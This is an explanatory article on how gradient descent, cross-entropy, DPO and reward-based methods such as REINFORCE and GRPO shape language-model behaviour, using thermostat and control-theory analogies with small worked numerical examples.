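# How Gradient-Based Training and Feedback Signals Steer Learned Systems Toward Intended Objectives

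## Trained systems and the parts of a feedback loop

Training is how a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. The system produces an output, a procedure scores that output against some standard, and the score determines a small change to the system. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats, autopilots and cruise control, deals with similar cycles, in which a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a desired value and acts on the difference. Some researchers therefore describe training as a kind of feedback control. Whether they are right bears on the practical question of when a training signal that looks correct produces the behaviour the developers intended. The *intended objective* is what the developers want the system to do, including in situations that training never covers.

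### Weights and policies

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes a transformed version of the sum to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between units. If a unit has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. Changing the second weight to 1 raises the sum to 4. Large networks have billions of weights, and training usually changes only these numbers and leaves the network's layout alone.

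A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called *tokens*, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn. For example, a three-token response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 had a probability of 0.36.

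A language model's weights determine the probability of every possible response to a given prompt, so the model is what reinforcement learning calls a *policy*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. When developers train on human preferences, they usually treat a whole response as one action with one score.

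### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives a strong base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives the right name but continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model that has also gone through the later stages of training gives only the name and the dates of the president's two terms.

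The next stage is *fine-tuning on demonstrations*. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, so the model learns to answer prompts.

In *reward training*, the model produces its own responses, and a score called the *reward* determines which of them become more probable. For matters of taste and judgement, the score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human or AI preferences to predict which responses people will prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer.

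Recipes differ widely in how much data they use. By Lambert's account, the developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods carried over to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 demonstrations, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reward training. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully open recipe, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Leading developers now run many rounds of such training, testing between rounds until the results meet their specifications.

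Reward training starts from a model that can already write, and careless pursuit of reward can damage that ability. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same options:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all options of P × ln(P / Q)

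Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

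In the standard objective, which Lambert sets out, developers multiply the divergence by a chosen number β and subtract it from the reward. If the first answer has a reward of 1 and the second 0, the move to (0.9, 0.1) raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty is 0.037 when β is 0.1, so the move improves the policy's overall score, but when β is 2 the penalty is 0.74, which is more than the 0.4 gain in reward, and the policy would score better without the move.

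### A heated room

Control and feedback are often confused. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) defines control as the general problem of making a system behave as desired, and feedback as one technique for doing so. The example of a heated room is enough to introduce the terms used in both.

The *plant* is the thing to be controlled, here the room with its leaky walls. The *set-point* is the temperature the room should stay at, say 20 degrees. A *sensor*, the thermometer, measures the temperature, and the *error* is the set-point minus the measurement. The *controller* is the rule that turns the error into a command, and the *actuator*, the heater, carries out the command. Anything else that changes the temperature is a *disturbance*; the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* lecture notes mention doors opening and closing, the weather, and the number of people in the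 house.

A heater that runs at a fixed setting whatever the temperature works in *open loop*. If a thermometer controls the heater, the loop is *closed*, because the heater changes the temperature and the temperature changes the heater's output. Because of this circularity, Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that feedback systems often behave counterintuitively and have to be analysed as a whole. Small numerical examples make their behaviour easier to understand.

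A simple household thermostat only switches the heater on or off, so the temperature swings around the set-point. A *proportional* controller is gentler and supplies heat in proportion to the error. Let it be 10 degrees outside. In each step of time the room moves 10% of the way toward the outside temperature, while the heater adds 0.4 times the error. If T is the temperature now, then:

next temperature = T + 0.1 × (10 − T) + 0.4 × (20 − T)

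Starting from 10 degrees, the room warms to 14, then 16, 17 and 17.5, and the distance to 18 halves at every step. At 18 degrees, the room loses as much heat per step as the heater adds, 0.8 degrees, so the temperature stays 2 degrees below the set-point.

A proportional controller supplies heat only when there is an error, and a room needs a steady supply to stay at 20 degrees, so some error remains even when every part of the loop works correctly. A stronger response reduces the error. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the room settles at 19 degrees. No finite factor eliminates the error, and at 1.9 or above the room swings between too hot and too cold without settling.

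An open-loop heater set to add exactly 1 degree per step holds the room at 20 with no gap. But if the outside temperature drops to 5, that room falls to 15, while the room with the proportional controller falls only from 18 to 17. Bechhoefer makes the same comparison in general terms. Open-loop control can hit its target exactly if the designer knows the plant and the plant doesn't change. Feedback is for cases where the plant drifts or unforeseen disturbances occur.

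### Integral and derivative action

Nineteenth-century engineers ran into the leftover gap when they put proportional governors on steam engines. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell took up the problem in 1868, in what *Advanced Simplicity* (Recht, 2026) calls arguably the first modern paper on control theory. The remedy is *integral action*, in which the controller also keeps a running total of the error and supplies heat in proportion to it.

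heat added = 0.4 × error + 0.1 × (sum of all errors so far)

If the integral term is switched on while the room is stuck at 18, the error is 2, so the total begins to grow, and the heat grows with it. The room reaches 19.3 after five steps and 19.9 after ten, then settles at 20. The error is then zero, so the proportional term supplies no heat. The total has reached 10, however, so the integral term supplies 1 degree per step, which is the amount a room at 20 loses. If the outside temperature then drops to 5, the total climbs to 15 and the room returns to 20, even though the controller does not measure the outside temperature.

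Åström and Murray (2020) prove in the second edition of *Feedback Systems* that the result does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that the heat supplied and the error both settle at constant values. If the error were not zero, the total would keep changing, and so would the heat. This contradicts the assumption that the heat is constant, so the error must be zero.

The proof assumes very little about the plant, but it does require the system to settle, and too much integral action can prevent that. It also concerns the *measured* error. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too high, integral action will hold the room at 19 degrees while the display shows the intended 20. In Bechhoefer's analysis, a feedback loop cannot distinguish a sensor error from a change in the set-point.

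*Derivative action* responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room was at 14 degrees one step ago and is at 16 now, the error has fallen from 6 to 4. A derivative term with a factor of 0.2 then contributes −0.4, which reduces the heat from the proportional term's 1.6 to 1.2, so the heater eases off early while the room is warming quickly. Åström and Murray interpret this as acting on a short-term, straight-line forecast of the error. Derivative action damps overshoot and oscillation, but the term is zero when the temperature is steady, so it could not have closed the 2-degree gap. It also amplifies sensor noise, and engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of power-plant controllers in the Chinese province of Guangdong in which 94.4% used only proportional and integral action and 3.7% used all three, the combination known as PID control.

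### After the training stops

Lambert also describes a thermostat that has to learn when to run the heater. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and after many rounds of trial and error it arrives at a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

This example has two feedback loops that are easy to confuse. In the house, the temperature controls the heater and the heater changes the temperature. In training, the reward changes the rule and the rule determines the next reward. Only the loop in the house continues after training ends, so if the rule is bad in some circumstance that never came up during training, it stays bad.

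A language model in use is in the same position. A user who complains about an answer may well get a better one, because the model's next response is computed from text that now includes the complaint. The model's weights usually don't change. Developers can and do train a released model further, but that is a new round of training. They wanted the first round to produce good behaviour in use, after the corrections had stopped. They can't simply infer from their tests whether it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

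Recht writes in *Advanced Simplicity* that, mathematically, gradient descent, the basic procedure for computing changes to weights, "is literally integral control". It drives the gradient toward zero. The gradient is the list of rates at which the training loss (a number that training is meant to reduce) changes as each weight changes. If he is right, integral action guarantees a zero gradient only if the loop settles, and that gradient is measured on the training data, by the training signal, for as long as training runs.

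Someone could use a feedback controller to find the right heater setting in mild weather, then lock the heater at that setting and remove the thermometer. The setting came from feedback, but the room is now in open loop and will stay at 20 degrees only until the weather changes. Is "feedback control" an accurate, partial, or misleading description of how training steers a system toward its intended objective?

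## Loss functions and gradient updates

A neural network's wrong prediction comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and nobody knows what value any one of them should have. The error therefore can't be turned directly into a correction, the way a thermostat's controller turns an error in degrees into heat. Instead, developers reduce the error to a single number, the *loss*, compute its gradient, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

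### From a wrong prediction to a gradient

At each position in a text, the last layer of a language model produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(logit k) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them.

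The usual loss in pretraining and in fine-tuning on demonstrations is *cross-entropy*. When one token is correct, it is simply the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the second token is correct, the loss is −ln(0.245), or 1.41. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' losses. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02.

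To find the gradient, substitute the softmax formula into the loss:

loss = ln(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token

The first term changes with logit k at a rate of exp(logit k) divided by the sum, which is the probability of token k. The second term contributes −1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Therefore:

gradient on logit k = predicted probability of k − target probability of k

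The target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, so the gradient in the example is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Raising the second logit by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0076. A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the logits to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. The probabilities become 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60.

The correction to the logits is proportional to the error, as it was in the heated room. Once the correct token has a probability of 0.99, its entry in the gradient is only −0.01. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) reports that gradients shrank during fine-tuning on demonstrations as the target tokens became more probable.

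*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) also derives the gradient for squared error, which has an extra factor of p × (1 − p) compared with cross-entropy, where p is the predicted probability. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the logit is about −0.002 with squared error and −0.999 with cross-entropy, so a confident mistake would hardly change a model trained with squared error.

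Training data often contain different continuations of the same text. If 70% of the documents that contain the start of a certain sentence complete it correctly and 30% repeat a popular misconception, the average gradient is zero when the model gives the two completions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Raising the probability of the correct completion above 0.7 would increase the loss.

### Forward pass, backward pass and weight step

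Training cannot adjust the logits directly, because the network computes them afresh from its weights for every input. The gradient has to travel back to the weights. A very small network is enough to follow the calculation. It has one input, one hidden unit and three logits:

hidden value = u × input

logits = (v1 × hidden value, v2 × hidden value, v3 × hidden value)

Let the input be 2, u be 0.5, and the three v weights be 2, 1 and 0.

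The *forward pass* computes the output and stores the intermediate values. The hidden value is 1, so the logits are again 2, 1 and 0. If the second token is correct, the loss is 1.41.

The *backward pass* starts from the gradient on the logits and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. Each v weight multiplies the hidden value of 1, so the v weights have the same gradients as their logits, 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. The hidden value affects all three logits, so its gradient is 2 × 0.665 − 1 × 0.755 + 0 × 0.090 = 0.575. The weight u multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is 2 × 0.575 = 1.15.

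The *weight step* then changes all four weights at once:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a *learning rate* of 0.1, u becomes 0.385 and the v weights become 1.933, 1.076 and −0.009. In another forward pass, the second token's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.297 and the loss falls to 1.21. The probability rises even though the second token's logit falls from 1 to 0.83, because the first token's logit falls further. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its weight and adding the results predicts a drop in loss of 0.23, but the actual drop is 0.19. The gradient gives the slopes at the old weights, and developers take many small steps because those slopes change as the weights move.

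The backward pass is *backpropagation*. It reuses the stored values and each layer's result, so it finds the gradients of all the weights with roughly the computation of two more forward passes. Changing the weights one at a time and measuring the loss would take one forward pass per weight. Real networks also transform the sum inside each unit, and backpropagation multiplies by the slope of that transformation. In the perceptron of 1958, the output jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the slope was zero everywhere else and no gradient could pass through. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) credit backpropagation and smooth units with making multilayer networks practical to train, and note that backpropagation is closely related to optimal control.

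### Minibatches, learning rates and Adam

Developers want to reduce the average loss over the whole training set, but computing its gradient exactly would take a pass through all the data for every step. *Stochastic gradient descent* instead uses a new small random sample, a *minibatch*, for each step. Suppose three examples give gradients of 4, −1 and 0 for some weight. The average is 1, so a step using all three would lower the weight, but a minibatch that contains only the second example raises it. As Ren points out, a single minibatch step is not guaranteed to lower the total loss. But each step takes far less computation, and the errors tend to average out over many steps. The noise can also help the weights leave shallow dips in the loss.

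The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training and lower it later. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise. Fine-tuning rates can be tiny. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) used 0.0000005 with four examples per step.

*Adam*, a widely used optimiser, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average s of their squares. With common settings, the rule is:

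m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

s = 0.999 × old s + 0.001 × gradient²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / √s

Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to √s to avoid dividing by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, m / √s is 1 for both, so both move by the learning rate. If a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, m stays close to zero, so each step is about a twentieth of the learning rate.

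In plain gradient descent, a weight equals its starting value minus a running total of scaled gradients, which makes Recht's comparison with integral control easy to see. Adam fits the comparison less well because its correction is not proportional to the error. If every gradient halves, m and √s eventually halve too, so the steps end up the same size as before.

### How an update changes other outputs

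Every input passes through the same weights, so a step computed on one example also changes the output on others. Consider a model with two weights that scores how strongly an assistant should refuse a request:

refusal score = w1 × (1 if the request seeks help with causing harm, otherwise 0) + w2 × (1 if the request contains a violent word, otherwise 0)

Request A, "How do I kill my neighbour?", has both features and a target score of 1. Request B, "How do I kill a frozen program?", has only the second feature and a target score of 0. Both weights start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error.

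Training on A with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.1. The score on A rises to 0.2, as intended. The score on B also rises, to 0.1, although B was not used in the update and its score was already correct.

The side effect follows from the chain rule. Training on A changes each weight by the learning rate, times the error on A, times the rate at which the output on A depends on that weight. Each of these changes alters the output on B at the rate at which B depends on the same weight. Adding up over all the weights gives:

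change in output on B ≈ learning rate × similarity of A and B × error on A

The error is the target minus the output. The similarity between A and B is the sum, over all weights, of the rate at which A's output changes with that weight times the same rate for B. Researchers call this sum the *neural tangent kernel*. In the refusal model, A and B share one feature and their similarity is 1, so the formula gives 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. A's similarity to itself is 2, and its similarity to a request with neither feature is 0.

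The formula is exact for this model because the rates never change. In a deep network it holds approximately for small steps, and the similarities change during training. *Controlled Descent Training* (Andersson, Varga et al., 2023) describes the whole training process in this form, using a table of similarities between every pair of examples. Computing the table for a large network takes a great deal of computation. Adam complicates the formula too, because dividing by √s changes how much each weight contributes to the similarity.

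Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the formula to models with a softmax output by adding one factor to account for probabilities having to sum to 1. In a demonstration, they trained a small network on a picture of a handwritten 4. The update also raised the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changed the network's predictions for pictures of a 0. Over many updates, such effects led the network to assign extra probability to "9" for pictures of a 4.

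Side effects can also temporarily protect a model from errors in its data. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and followed examples whose labels did not fit their position. The prediction for such an example first moved toward the class of its neighbours, because updates on the neighbours changed it too. Once the network had fitted the neighbours, their errors were small and their updates had little effect. The prediction then moved toward the example's own label, which lowered the loss but made the prediction worse.

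Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned several small open language models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of many responses other than the training target. Rephrasings of the correct response became more probable at first and then less probable, as the error on the target shrank and its effect on similar text weakened. The probability of random strings of words fell throughout. The probability of responses to other questions in the training set kept rising, even when the model was given a question they did not answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuning can strengthen a kind of hallucination in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. The measurements fit this explanation but do not establish that it accounts for hallucinations in larger models.

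The theory has limits too. Ren's account of training over many steps assumes that the similarities keep roughly the same ranking, which his measurements on digits support for most of training but not early on. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) cautions that theorems for networks whose internal features barely change may explain why training converges without explaining how networks acquire new features.

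### Preferred answers that become less likely

Some training methods make certain responses less likely as well as making others more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. Its loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this comparison, it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls proportionally faster.

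DPO can make preferred responses less likely even as it widens the gap between them and rejected ones. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on a model with 410 million weights, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 on average and that of rejected responses by 26.35, so the gap grew by 14.45. For a 100-token response, a fall of 11.9 makes each token about 11% less likely on average, and the whole response about 150,000 times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a drop for both kinds of response on test data as well.

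Ren and Sutherland found that much of the missing probability had moved to the tokens that were already most likely. The three-token example shows how this can happen. The probabilities again start at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but this time one full step pushes the *third* token down by increasing its loss. The logits become 2.665, 1.245 and −0.910, and the probabilities become 0.788, 0.190 and 0.022. The first token gains probability, and the second loses it although the update did not target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove for simple classifiers that the most likely of the other options always gains probability, and that the effect is stronger when the penalised option was already unlikely.

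DPO also pushes the preferred response up, so that response loses probability only if squeezing outweighs the push. Ren and Sutherland argue that this happens when people or another model wrote the responses, because the trained model then tends to assign the rejected response a low probability from the start. In their experiments, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while nearly everything else they tracked became less likely. The top choices do not necessarily make a good response, and the shift toward them may be one reason models sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

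Training a model to favour one response over another can make the preferred response less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) attributes mainly to preferred and rejected responses that are too similar inside the model. Suppose that a network summarises a prompt in a single number h, and that each token's logit is h times a fixed value: 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If h is −1, the probabilities are 0.013 for "Yes", 0.265 for "No" and 0.721 for "Never". Developers who prefer "No" to "Never" train the model to increase the logit of "No" minus that of "Never", which equals h. Raising h to 1 makes "No" more likely than "Never", but the probability of "No" falls to 0.047 and that of "Never" to 0.017, while "Yes" rises to 0.936.

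Real models have many more dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found a similar outcome when they trained a model with a billion weights on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a more practical test, they used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Removing the pairs whose responses were most alike in the model's internal representations largely prevented the drop.

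The two explanations are compatible. The kernel formula implies that lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of a preferred response that resembles it, and softmax then moves probability to other tokens. The remedies give some evidence about how much each part matters. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with ordinary DPO after four passes, and with Claude it won 60%.

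Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy of making rejected responses more likely beforehand, but preferred responses still fell by 12.2, slightly more than without it. Unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that the squeezing became weaker. The remedy therefore seems to help without solving the problem. Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the downward push on a rejected response once it has become unlikely. Preferred responses then gained 1.2 and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4. The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 8.5, compared with 14.45 under ordinary DPO, so judging by the gap alone would favor ordinary DPO.

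Reward training can narrow a model's behaviour because updates also affect tokens and contexts they didn't target. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that two models represented different texts in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other (1 would mean the same direction). As a result, rewarding a token in one context tends to make it more likely in others. Because the model mostly produces tokens that are already likely, rewards make those tokens even more likely. Penalties can have the same effect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when training penalises a wrong token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most.

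### Loss, training behaviour and the intended objective

The DPO results show that a falling loss does not always mean better behaviour, even on the training examples. A loss can also fall without changing behaviour. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the cross-entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.01, but a program that always picks the most likely token still picks the same one. Cross-entropy also scores each token given the correct preceding text. In use, a model continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, so a low loss on a demonstration does not guarantee that the model will produce a similar response.

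Good behaviour on the training data, in turn, does not guarantee that the model has met the intended objective. Suppose the refusal model's training data contain only requests with both features, which have a target of 1, and requests with neither, which have a target of 0. The second group gives a score of 0 whatever the weights are. The first group only requires that w1 + w2 = 1. All of these settings have a loss of zero:

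| w1 (harmful aim) | w2 (violent word) | Score: harmful, violent word | Score: "kill a frozen program" | Score: harmful, no violent word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The developers want the behavior in the first row. The third row is a keyword filter, which refuses to help with the frozen program and accepts politely worded harmful requests. The gradient is zero in every row, so a training loop that drives the gradient to zero can stop at any of them.

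The zero-loss setting that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The two weights always receive the same gradient from this data, so the difference between them never changes. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0, 0.6), it ends at (0.2, 0.8), which is close to the keyword filter. If someone thought to add the frozen-program request to the data with a target of 0, (1, 0) would be the only setting with zero loss.

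Some ties are harmless. In the small network with a hidden unit, doubling u and halving all the v weights leaves the output unchanged for every input. In other ties, as in the table, the settings agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Large networks have too many weights for anyone to list the ties and check which kind each one is. Zhao names the training algorithm's own bias toward some of these solutions over others as one of the main questions in the theory of deep learning.

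## Rewards and preferences as training signals

A demonstration contains the right answer, so cross-entropy can push a model toward that answer even if the model would never have produced it, whereas a reward applies only to what the model produced. When a model writes a solution to a maths problem and a checking program returns 0, the developers learn that this solution failed, but not what a successful one looks like. They also can't backpropagate through the checking program, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 with no slope in between. Reward training instead changes how likely the model is to repeat the responses it has tried.

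### From a score to an update

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and let r(y) be that response's reward. Developers want to increase the average reward:

average reward = sum over all responses of p(y) × r(y)

Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so:

gradient of average reward = sum over all responses of r(y) × gradient of p(y)

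Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. But the gradient of ln p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), which allows a substitution:

gradient of average reward = sum over all responses of p(y) × r(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

Each response now counts in proportion to its probability, so the sum is an average over the responses the policy produces. This average is the *policy gradient*, and developers can estimate it by drawing some responses, scoring them and averaging. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest estimate, REINFORCE, as unbiased but noisy.

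Much of the noise comes from the level of the rewards. If they all lie between 10 and 11, every sampled response gets a strong push upward, and the policy improves only through small differences between large pushes. Subtracting the same number from every reward removes this problem without changing the gradient on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0. The usual choice is the policy's average reward on the prompt. What remains is the *advantage*:

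advantage = reward − average reward

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of ln p(sampled response)

The last factor is the gradient used in fine-tuning on demonstrations. Reward training treats each sampled response as a demonstration and scales the update by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the update.

In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the second token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.245. If the model draws the second token, the advantage is 0.755 and a step of size 1 changes the logits by (−0.502, 0.570, −0.068). If it draws the first token, the advantage is −0.245 and the change is (−0.082, 0.060, 0.022). The third token's logit rises when the first token is drawn, even though the third token also earns 0, because that draw provides evidence only about the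 first token.

Averaging over all possible draws gives a simple formula for each logit:

average change in logit k = p(k) × (reward of k − average reward)

For the second token, the average change in the logit is 0.245 × 0.755, or 0.185, whereas a label would change it by 0.755. The gap is far wider for unlikely answers. If the only correct answer has a probability of 0.001, a label raises its logit by 0.999. The policy gradient raises it by only about 0.001 on average, because 999 out of 1,000 samples are wrong answers.

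### Groups of answers

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates the average reward by sampling several responses to the same prompt. It also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and one answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. If four of the eight answers were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

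If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem does not update the model's weights. The same happens when all eight are correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 7.7%, and at 0.01% it is 0.08%, or about one group in 1,250.

Reward training therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, connects this need to the growing importance of *mid-training*, in which developers continue next-token training on text that resembles the tasks to come. This can give the model some initial successes for rewards to reinforce.

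The same limit applies to behaviour that developers want to remove, because rewards can't directly correct a behaviour that the policy never produces in training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 5.3 million responses produced by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero during reward training. If such a model gave a particular harmful response once in 100 million attempts, there would be a 95% chance that the response never appeared in training. After release, 100 million requests would produce it about once. Training can also miss a common behaviour if it occurs only in situations that the training prompts leave out.

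Training on sampled responses still changes behaviour that was never sampled, because all responses depend on the same weights. Penalising one kind of harmful advice may well make a related kind rarer. But the earlier experiments with preference pairs showed that such side effects can also make unwanted behaviour more common, and the change won't affect any score if the behaviour is never sampled.

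### Credit for individual steps

A solution can run to thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each token contributed to that score. GRPO in its basic form gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the only correct response in a group of eight begins with "Okay" and includes a pointless detour, the tokens in both get the same advantage of +2.65 as those in the step that solved the problem.

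Much of this misplaced credit cancels over many groups, because "Okay" occurs in failed answers about as often as in correct ones, while the decisive step occurs mostly in correct ones. But the cancellation takes many samples, and it fails for any habit that correlates with success. If a model's correct answers tend to sound more confident than its wrong ones, training will make a confident tone more likely, even though the tone did nothing to solve the problems.

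A *critic* is a second network that estimates the reward an unfinished response will eventually receive. If the estimate is 0.6 before a step and 0.2 after it, the step can receive an advantage of −0.4 even if the model later finds the right answer. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, uses a critic and also limits how much one round of updates can change the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that methods without a critic now dominate, and that nearly all methods assign credit from complete responses. Some researchers argue that critics would help on long tasks.

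Developers can base a reward on the final result alone (an *outcome* reward) or grade each step (a *process* reward). If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, leaving the final answer correct, an outcome reward gives it full marks, while a process reward can penalise both mistakes.

Paying people to label each step of a solution is expensive. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe PRM800K, a dataset for which people graded individual steps of mathematical reasoning on a large scale. A cheaper method has the model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how many attempts reach the correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step three but only one of eight succeeds after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. Research cited in the survey found that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. A continuation can recover from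 an earlier error or fail because of a new one, so the count reflects the model's ability as well as the quality of the step.

### Information per episode

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one complete attempt, such as one response. A reward that only marks an episode right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It supplies less when the result is predictable. The average is 0.54 bits if the model succeeds one time in eight, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

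Demonstrations supply much more information than rewards. A label's information in bits is its cross-entropy loss divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The label in the three-token example had a loss of 1.41, so it supplied about 2 bits. A demonstration has a label at every token. Thinking Machines estimates that for episodes thousands of tokens long, a model absorbs roughly 1/1,000 as much information per token from reward training as from supervised training.

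In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. At one bit of feedback per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes come to less than 700 kilobytes. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, so the weights have room for about 3 bits per token of text.

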